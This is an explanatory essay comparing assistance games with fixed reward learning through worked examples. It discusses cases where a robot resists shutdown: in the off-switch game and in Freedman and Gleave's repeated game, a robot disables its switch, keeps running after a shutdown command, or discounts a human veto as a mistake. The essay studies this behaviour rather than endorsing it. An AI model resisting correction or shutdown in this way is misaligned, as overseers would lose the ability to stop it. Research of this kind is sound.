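# Assistance versus fixed reward learning: which advantages survive manipulation and a large capability gap

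## Two ways for a machine to learn what a person wants

Assistance and fixed reward learning are two designs for a machine that must serve a person's wishes when nobody has managed to write them down. In fixed reward learning, the machine uses human feedback to infer what the person wants, then acts on its conclusion. In assistance, the machine remains uncertain about the person's wishes and keeps learning about them while it helps. Supporters of assistance expect such a machine to ask useful questions, wait when it is unsure and let people stop it. Critics reply that these habits last only as long as the machine has something to learn from the person. A much more capable machine could shape the evidence it learns from, or stop needing that evidence.

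Specifying a person's wishes by hand easily goes wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Both designs try to learn the objective from the person instead.

### A pile of papers

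Suppose Ruth leaves ten sheets of paper on the kitchen table every evening, and her household robot can either recycle the pile or leave it alone. Ruth may want a clear table at night, in which case each recycled sheet is worth +1 to her, or she may want to find her papers where she left them, in which case each recycled sheet is worth −2.

| Robot's action | Ruth wants a clear table | Ruth wants her papers |
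|---|---|---|
| Recycle the pile | +10 | −20 |
| Leave the pile | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The *reward parameter*, written θ, identifies the true column. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "recycle whatever is on the table at ten o'clock".

The robot starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ before it has any evidence. If the prior is 0.7 for "clear" and 0.3 for "keep", recycling has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. This is slightly better than doing nothing, so a robot that had to act on the prior alone would recycle the pile.

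### From behaviour to evidence

To do better, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how likely each of Ruth's actions is under each value of θ. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to pick better actions but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here s is the situation, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward Ruth can expect if she takes action a now and acts sensibly afterwards. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action, or splits evenly between actions that tie for best.

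Ruth now walks past the table. She could drop the top sheet in the bin, or she could square up the pile and move on. Squaring the pile is worth 0 to her either way. Binning the sheet is worth +1 if she wants a clear table and −2 if she wants her papers. (The example ignores everything that happens later, so these numbers are the Q values.) She squares the pile. With β = 1, the model gives that action a probability of

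- 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if she wants a clear table;
- 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 if she wants her papers.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The updated probability of "keep", called the *posterior*, is (0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.58. Recycling the pile now has an expected reward of about −7.5, so the gesture has reversed the robot's decision.

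What the robot learns depends heavily on β, which the designer has to choose or estimate. At β = 0 the robot would have learned nothing from the gesture, and at β = 5 the same gesture would have raised "keep" to about 98%. In simulations of robot navigation, however, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best with a middling β, because many different reward functions predict the same behaviour when the robot expects that behaviour to be perfect.

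*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) derives an exact limit on how much a robot can learn from a person's move, using an example in which the two build one of two block shapes together. The person's next move is the only good move for the shape she wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape. Seeing it can therefore only double the odds that she wants the first shape, even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational. If b is the prior probability of the shape she wants, the posterior is 2b / (1 + b), so a prior of 1/4 rises to 2/5. Whenever b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below 1/2, and neither of her two sensible moves prevents the robot from finishing the wrong shape. For a restricted class of tasks, the paper overcomes this limit with a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it.

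Both designs need a human model and inherit its errors. *Misspecification* means the human model is wrong, or the person's true reward is missing from the set the machine considers. A robot that considers only "clear" and "keep" cannot discover that Ruth wants the papers in a drawer.

### Learn first, then act

In fixed reward learning, the robot infers the reward in one stage and acts on it in another. In stage one, it collects feedback D, such as demonstrations, corrections, ratings or answers, and computes the posterior P(θ | D) or a single best estimate. The designers then freeze the result. In stage two, the robot follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the frozen result, and nothing Ruth does after that changes its objective. If she takes a sheet back out of the recycling, the robot plans around her hand as it would any other moving object and no longer treats her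 action as evidence about θ. Engineers can run stage one again, but the robot doesn't consider that possibility when it plans.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers commonly use to turn a language model into an assistant, works this way. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as learning a reward function from human feedback and training the assistant's policy to maximise it.

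In an active variant, the machine chooses its questions. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a work on teaching robots through comparisons, explains that this is useful because a person reveals very little each time she says which of two robot trajectories she prefers, and human answers take effort to collect. In Ruth's kitchen, the robot might show her pictures of two tidied tables, use her reply to choose the next pair, and repeat until it reaches its limit on questions. It asks all of these questions before the freeze and none in stage two.

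### Learning and acting in one game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described an assistance game as a decision problem with two players who share a goal and differ in their information: the person knows the goal, and the system has to learn it by interacting with her. His 2016 paper with colleagues gives the standard formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL game consists of

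- a set of states s of the world, such as what is on the table and who is in the room;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the person and a set $a^R$ for the robot;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which give the chance of each next state;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and one shared reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
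- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are first drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share a reward, but the robot's policy takes only the history of states and actions as input. The robot's objective is therefore always to maximise Ruth's reward, and only its estimate of θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that this differs from copying her reward function into the machine, since a robot that infers that Ruth wants coffee should make her a cup, not start wanting coffee itself.

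With two players choosing policies at once, this looks like a hard problem in game theory. It gets simpler once the person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is fixed, for instance by the Boltzmann model. Ruth's behaviour then follows known probabilities, like the weather, and the robot can average over it:

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

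The assistant is the only decision-maker left, and it faces a world with one hidden component, θ, about which Ruth's visible actions give clues. Planning theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes it as several worlds that look identical, one for each goal the person might have. The assistant is in one of them but doesn't know which. For example, it could be in a kitchen where Ruth likes clear tables or in an identical one where she wants her papers.

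The robot can plan using only the current state and its posterior over θ, which together summarize everything it has seen. A good plan accounts for how that posterior may change, so "leave the pile until Ruth has walked past" can be the best plan even when the robot's only goal is to get Ruth what she wants.

Optimal assistance is hard to compute. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when nothing in the environment is random, so in practice no fast method will work for every case. Computing the person's policy as well is even harder. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original reduction of CIRL to a POMDP produces a set of actions that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. The paper's more efficient method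 relies on the fact that the person has full information.

### Fixed reward learning as a game in two halves

Fixed reward learning is a special case of an assistance game, in which the person gives information only in the first half and the robot acts alone in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the second half the robot should maximise reward for the average θ under its posterior, since it will receive no further evidence.

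Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot treats her two items as a demonstration of what she likes best, and her θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it as the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Over both turns, starting with one of each yields 51 and starting with two staples yields 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better when θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45.

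So a person who understands the robot has reason to teach it rather than just show it what she likes. In the same paper's simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, teaching demonstrations did better than plain ones on every measure. An algorithm played the person, so the tests show that teaching works better but not whether people actually do it. The incentive to teach matters for both designs, because a robot will misinterpret someone who is teaching if its model of the human assumes plain demonstrations.

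### Where assistance games came from

The idea predates the name. A 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled a computer assistant as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) then introduced *hidden-goal Markov decision processes*, and the 2014 journal article developed them and tested them in settings that included a desktop tool that guesses which folder a user is looking for. The model there includes the user's policy, which need not be optimal in any sense.

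CIRL's main departure in 2016 was to make the person a player with choices of her own, which gives her an incentive to teach the machine. Shah and colleagues then compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (NeurIPS 2020). Laidlaw and colleagues credit them with proving that assisting a person whose policy is fixed amounts to solving a POMDP. Their comparison assumes agents that solve the stated problem perfectly, so it is much more useful for choosing which problem to set a machine than for predicting what current training methods would produce.

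### The claimed advantages, and three kinds of capability gap

People who favour assistance claim four advantages for it. The machine remains uncertain about the person's preferences during deployment, because its estimate of them is never frozen. It seeks information from her only when an answer could improve its later actions. It defers to her, even letting her switch it off, when her decision is likely to be better informed than its own. And it learns while acting, so if Ruth squares up her papers at nine o'clock, that can change what the robot does at ten.

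Each of these claims assumes that the person has information the machine lacks and that her actions are honest evidence of it. A much more capable machine can undermine these assumptions in three ways, and arguments about assistance go wrong when they conflate the three.

A gap in *knowledge* means that the machine knows facts the person lacks. CIRL rules this out by definition, since both players see the full state and θ is the only private information. In a real kitchen, the robot may have read that the fourth sheet is a bill due tomorrow while Ruth has not. This weakens the case for deference most, because her order to recycle the pile might rest on a mistake. It also makes her behaviour less informative, because if she lets the bill go, the robot learns little about whether she wants it paid.

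A gap in *prediction* means the machine can forecast what the person will do or say. This threatens information-seeking and lasting uncertainty. A robot that can forecast Ruth's answer gains nothing by asking her. If the forecast comes from a misspecified model of her, the robot stops asking too early.

*Influence* is the machine's power to change what the person believes, does or wants. It threatens learning while acting, because her behaviour may reflect the robot's earlier moves as much as her own preferences. It also threatens deference, since a robot that can talk Ruth out of reaching for the switch hasn't really left the decision with her. The standard definitions exclude part of this problem by holding θ constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences vary from round to round, but fixes the whole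 sequence before play starts, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

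## Asking, waiting and learning while acting

A robot that expects to learn more about a person's wishes can plan around that expectation, unlike a robot with a fixed objective. Most of the case that Shah and colleagues made for assistance in 2020 follows from this difference. Rohin Shah, the first author, described it on the podcast TalkRL as the difference between having separate modules for learning and acting and having a single module that does both. An assistant learns about θ only because it predicts that knowing more will help it get more reward later.

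Fixed reward learning is an assistance game in which all communication happens at the start, so the assistant can follow any plan the reward learner can. If both have the same prior and the same correct model of the human, an optimal assistant does at least as well in expectation as the reward learner.

This comparison concerns how machines reason once deployed, which Shah separates from how engineers train them. Engineers can use human feedback to train a system that behaves like either an assistant or a reward learner. A language model trained with RLHF could in principle ask its user a clarifying question and act on the answer, even though its training followed the two-stage process.

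### Making the crust first

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. A sensible robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting apple pie, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.2 to cherry. The right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one is worth 2. Each hour she spends at home waiting for her pie subtracts 2 from this value, and answering a question subtracts 0.5. The crust takes an hour to make, and the remaining steps take another hour in total. The robot has the whole afternoon free.

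| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess apple and have the pie ready when Alice arrives | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
| Do nothing until she arrives, ask, then bake | 10 − 0.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Make the crust, ask when she arrives, then finish | 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5 |

The *value of information* is the expected gain from hearing her answer y before choosing an action a:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

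The robot gets a reward of 10 with the answer and 6 with its best guess, so it should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 4. If it has spent the afternoon idle, the penalty is 4.5 (two hours of waiting plus the question), and it should guess. If the crust is ready, the penalty is only 2.5, and it should ask. The early work is valuable partly because it reduces the penalty for asking later.

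A two-stage robot has to finish learning before it starts cooking. If its learning stage ends in the afternoon, it must guess, and it gets 6. If the stage runs until Alice is home, it gets 5.5. It can't choose the plan worth 7.5, because the module that cooks can't ask questions.

This advantage depends on timing. If the robot had asked Alice at breakfast, both designs would have scored 9.5. Fixed reward learning loses when the answer arrives late or when nobody could have known in advance which questions would come up, which is the case in a lot of ordinary help, but not all of it.

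The advantage also shrinks as the robot gets better at predicting Alice. If the robot assigns apple a probability of p, guessing apple is worth 2 + 8p. This exceeds 7.5 when p is above about 0.69, and an optimal assistant then bakes the apple pie without asking.

For a robot with a frozen objective, waiting also uses up time and provides no information that could change its estimate of what Alice wants. Such a robot can still be cautious. As Shah pointed out on TalkRL, a reward learner can keep its whole distribution over reward functions and plan for the worst case, or for the fifth percentile, instead of the average. In Ruth's kitchen, a worst-case planner would leave the papers on the table, since recycling them might make her worse off by 20. But it would leave them there every night, even if Ruth threw the whole pile away herself each morning.

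### Which questions are worth asking

Active reward learning lets a machine choose its questions, but this does not close the gap, because the machine can still ask questions whose answers it will never use. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers reveal something about θ, but the last is useless in practice because aliens will almost certainly never arrive. A learning module cannot detect this without information about the robot's plans.

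A common way to choose questions is by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want any of four house colours. Asking which one yields 2 bits, while asking about the pie filling yields about 1.5, so a robot that ranks questions by bits asks about the paint first. But suppose the chance that it will ever have to paint the house is one in a thousand, and the right colour is worth 10 and a wrong one 2. A guess would be worth 4 on average, so knowing the colour would add 6 if the robot had to paint. The answer is therefore worth 0.001 × 6 = 0.006, far less than the 0.5 lost by bothering her. An assistant can wait to ask until painting becomes likely, for example when somebody buys paint.

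*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a method that chooses both what to ask and when to ask it, so as to maximise the expected value of the query. The robot asks sparingly while it works, and each question is an easy choice between two actions. This criterion steers the robot away from questions whose answers wouldn't help it act. It also solves much of the timing problem, since the robot can still ask after deployment. But a robot that keeps revising its objective while it works is no longer doing fixed reward learning in the strict sense.

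Better questions alone still don't produce the pie plan. The part of the robot that cooks must also take into account that an answer is coming, or it has no reason to make a crust that suits all three fillings.

People often suggested to Shah and his colleagues that a reward learner could alternate between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. Their paper includes this *interactive reward learning* to show why it falls short. Neither module plans for what the other will do, so the acting module treats the current reward estimate as final. Alice's robot would finish the crust and go on to add the apples. It would make the better pie only if the schedule happened to switch to learning just as the crust was done and Alice was home. Engineers could fix this by making each module plan for the other, but the resulting system would be an assistant.

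### Learning from what people do

People reveal a lot without being asked. In another of Shah's examples, a robot starts the evening by loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher, an obviously useful job. While doing this, it notices a person collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

To do this, the robot must do more than predict the person's next move. A system that only predicted her behaviour might start collecting the ingredients itself. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticise autocomplete tools such as Copilot, because an assistant's actions should complement the user's.

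A reward learner can also learn from watching, as Shah grants, but it can only apply what it learns on a later occasion. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually treats the demonstration as one episode and the robot's own work as another. The robot would watch someone bake an entire cake and help the next time. She goes without help only once if she bakes the same cake every week, but if she bakes something different each time, the recorded demonstrations may never match what she is doing now. The advantage of assistance is therefore small for routine tasks and larger for tasks that are one-off or where the person's wishes only become clear as she goes.

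Some evidence about what people want is available before anyone acts. Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase on a table where one careless nudge would break it suggests that somebody wants it whole. The robot can infer this only if it knows that broken vases are hard to mend. The squared-up papers on Ruth's table are the same sort of evidence.

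A robot that optimised a reward inferred in this way would try to leave everything as it found it, which Shah calls a status quo bias. He therefore uses the evidence to form a prior that the robot can revise through later interaction with the person. A fixed reward learner could start from the same prior but could not revise it once it began acting.

All of this describes perfect agents, but there has since been some progress on building real ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned over all the rounds and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. Those policies map the hidden state directly to a pair of actions. The pie plan is instead useful because one step prepares for another.

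### Teaching, and reading actions as teaching

So far the person has acted as usual while the robot learned from her. If she knows that it is learning, she may act differently, as the paperclip maker did when she gave up a little reward to show the workshop robot that she was nearly indifferent.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a *literal* person, who simply pursues what she wants, from a *pedagogic* person, who chooses her actions partly for what they will teach a robot that takes her literally. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, while a *pragmatic* robot assumes that she is teaching and reads more into what she does.

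In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task, the result can depend heavily on how the robot interprets the person's move. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places a third beside the stack or on top of it, and the robot places the fourth. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1.

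Suppose she wants the wide shape and the robot initially gives it probability b = 0.2. If she places her block at the side, a literal robot raises that probability to at most 2b / (1 + b), here 1/3, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, she spoils the wide shape herself.

This cap on the robot's belief has a general form. Suppose her goal allows k equally good moves, a rival goal allows m, with m at least as large as k, and the move she makes is good for both. Then even a perfectly rational person can raise the literal robot's belief in her goal to no more than

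$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

When k and m are equal, this is just b, and she has told the robot nothing.

A pragmatic robot gets past the cap by reasoning one level further. It imagines a person who is anticipating a literal robot, one that usually picks its best action but sometimes slips. If that imagined robot follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, it answers a side move with another side move about 34% of the time, and a top move with another top move about 12% of the time. The imagined person can then work out her expected score:

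| | She plays side | She plays top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she ignored the robot, placing her block on top or at the side would suit the tall shape equally well. When she accounts for the robot's possible mistakes, she prefers the top, because that makes them less likely. A side move therefore makes sense only if she wants the wide shape. When the pragmatic robot sees a side move, it places its own block at the side and completes the wide shape.

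Signalling doesn't lower her score here, since either shape can still earn the full 2. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in any task where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the achievable score, one round of this reasoning gives the pair an optimal strategy. It also takes little computation, which grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

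The robot becomes certain only in the limit where the person never errs. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 on the scores above, a side move raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.20 to 0.31, and the pragmatic robot still builds the tall one. With β = 5, the probability rises to about 0.71, which is enough for the robot to build the wide one.

### When people do not teach

The pragmatic robot gains a lot from a person who teaches, so it matters how well it does with a person who doesn't. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

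Say the robot starts at 50% and then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. If the person was in fact literal, the pragmatic robot has become certain on the strength of what may have been a coin flip. Squaring the distance between the robot's probability and the truth, and averaging over all the cases, gives an error for each pairing:

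| Robot | Person | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game where person and robot share a payoff, though neighbouring pairs may tie. The proof is short:

- The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so with her it does at least as well as the literal robot.
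- Facing a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because she has adjusted her behaviour to that robot.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so with her the pragmatic robot cannot beat it.

The proof doesn't need people to teach perfectly. It only needs their teaching to be no worse than not teaching at all.

They then tried the idea on data from an experiment that Ho and colleagues had run with sixty people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants moved through small grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then act in a separate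 grid, and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse at identifying the true reward function from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal robot even with people who were teaching. It did slightly but not significantly worse, despite using a leading model of human teaching that researchers had fitted to these same data.

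Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for this. By their theorem, such variation hurts the pragmatic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can become better at predicting what people do while the robot that uses it becomes worse at inferring what those people want.

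I would be cautious about carrying this over to assistance as a whole.

The participants never saw a robot act on their demonstrations, so they could not notice a misreading and correct it. The experiment tests only the learning stage of a two-stage design. An assistant can also interpret demonstrations literally and still make the crust first, ask about the filling and fetch the mixing bowl.

However, the objection does apply to the block task. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, matching the robot's prior, and nobody makes a mistake. The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who teach, but only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to play side, which the robot interprets as a request for the wide one.

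Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic reasoning makes the robot respond more to what the person does, however accurate its model is, and this gives her more control over the outcome. The block task supports their claim about control. The literal robot succeeds 80% of the time but fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone can get either shape once they know that side means wide and top means tall.

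The reply changes the measure of success from average accuracy to what a person can achieve if she tries, but the theorem still holds. In this example, the pragmatic robot is more accurate on average only if more than half of people teach. The case for it is therefore strongest where people use the same robot often enough to learn its conventions. Lazarski and Fisac checked their method by calculation and not with human users, so we don't yet know whether people would learn those conventions. Milli and Dragan instead suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach.

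### What the robot has to get right

The robot estimates a question's value from its own probabilities, so an error in its human model can stop it from asking. Suppose Alice's robot gives apple a probability of 0.8 when the correct figure is 0.5. It expects 8.4 from guessing, so it skips the question. Guessing actually earns 6 on average, while asking would have earned 7.5. The robot can't distinguish this case from one where asking really would waste Alice's time.

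Help based on a wrong model of a person can be worse than no help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found in simulations that this could happen when the assistant ignored that the person was still learning which options were good for her.

The calculations also hold θ fixed. The robot waits for Alice because she already has a preference about the filling and will report it when she gets home. If the smell of baking apples would make her want apple, the robot could turn a wrong guess into a right one by changing what she wants, which the standard assistance game cannot represent.

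Finally, her answer is worth 4 only if it reflects what she wants. Suppose the robot tells Alice that it has already peeled the apples and asks whether apple would be all right. If she says yes out of politeness, whatever she would have preferred, her answer is worth nothing. A robot that takes her yes at face value will bake the apple pie and record that she wanted it, even if she didn't. Understanding her politeness gives the robot a reason to ask a neutral question instead.

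## Letting the person stop it

When Alice's robot asks about the filling, it still makes the final decision itself. A robot that defers leaves that decision to the person, who may switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason not to defer, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. The best-known argument that an assistant would be corrigible comes from a small game.

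### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with one action in mind. The action is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

- act at once, which earns U and bypasses her (disabling its off switch is one way to do this);
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

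A rational, informed person allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring therefore earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot has to choose using the average value of U, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so the same is true of the averages:

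$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Let G be the expected gain from the good cases, E[max(U, 0)], and L the expected loss from the bad ones, E[max(−U, 0)]. Deferring has expected value G, acting has G − L, and switching off has 0. Deferring is therefore better than the best alternative by the smaller of G and L. This advantage is positive as long as the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, however small either probability is.

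In Ruth's kitchen, recycling the pile is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise. With the original prior of p = 0.7, recycling without asking has an expected value of 1, while showing Ruth the pile and letting her decide has an expected value of 7.

The argument works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about U. Suppose it instead treated the switch as a random event that let the action proceed with probability q, whatever the value of U. Deferring would then be worth q × E[U], which is never better than the best of acting and switching off. A fixed reward learner is in this position after the freeze. A robot that is already certain of U also has nothing to learn from her. If she never errs, it is indifferent between deferring and choosing for itself. If she sometimes errs, it prefers to choose for itself.

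Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game makes the switch the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. The game also assumes that the person knows what the action would do. Later work on a partially observable off-switch game drops this assumption.

### How many mistakes deference survives

Now suppose Ruth makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether recycling is good or bad. Deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL. This beats switching off while e is below G / (G + L), and it beats acting while e is below L / (G + L). The robot therefore defers only while

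$$e \;<\; \frac{\min(G,\,L)}{G+L}$$

| Probability that recycling is good | Value of recycling without asking | Value of deferring if Ruth never errs | Robot defers while Ruth's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the top row, a robot that stops deferring leaves the pile alone, which does no harm. In the other two rows, it recycles the papers without asking. The robot's tolerance for mistakes is highest, at 50%, when p is 2/3 and it has no preference between recycling and leaving the pile. Above that point, the tolerance falls roughly in proportion to the robot's remaining doubt, so a robot with a tenth of the doubt tolerates about a tenth as many mistakes. The tolerance falls because the robot has become surer of the answer, even if Ruth's judgment is as good as ever. A robot that predicts people well will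 become sure sooner.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that recycling is good, and Ruth errs 10% of the time. The chance that she wants a clear table and presses the switch by mistake is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The chance that she wants her papers and presses it correctly is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The robot therefore puts the probability that a veto is a mistake at about 68%, and recycling still has a small positive expected value after she has told it to stop.

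Whether a robot defers depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the traveller is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the robot is 90% sure she would like it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and deferring to her is worth 40.5 if she never errs, so the robot books without asking if her error rate exceeds about 1.2%. At the same 90% confidence, the recycling robot would tolerate an error rate of 18%. The hotel robot tolerates less because a bad hotel loses only 5 on average while a good one gains 45, so a veto can prevent little harm and block a lot of good. A robot therefore defers most readily when it sees a risk of large losses, which is reassuring as long as it doesn't miss real risks.

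A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the Boltzmann model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

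Here C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. The other term is what it gains because she is more likely to allow an action that is good for her, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. This gain is too small in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

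*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tests several models of imperfect human judgement and proves that a robot facing a person with such judgement will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Some uncertainty may still not be enough, as the bottom row of the table shows.

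A designer could try to fix this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Adding uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Repeated decisions, mistaken commands and costly questions

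In the basic off-switch game, the robot makes one decision, the person never errs, and the robot loses nothing by asking her. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave drop these assumptions one at a time and find that each change can make disobeying the robot's best choice.

The first example is a game of 100 rounds, in which the robot can take action a, which loses 1 each time, or action b, which earns 1. In the first round it proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. If there were only one round, it should comply, since it has just learned that a is worth nothing or less. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the rest of this round, stay on and propose b, which could earn up to 99.

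Their fix is to give her another reply, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational person who knows that b is good will say "wait". If she tells the robot to shut down anyway, it can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose. However, this inference depends on her knowing what else the robot could do. A robot that has thought of a useful action she has never considered can attribute her command to ignorance, so it again has a reason to stay on.

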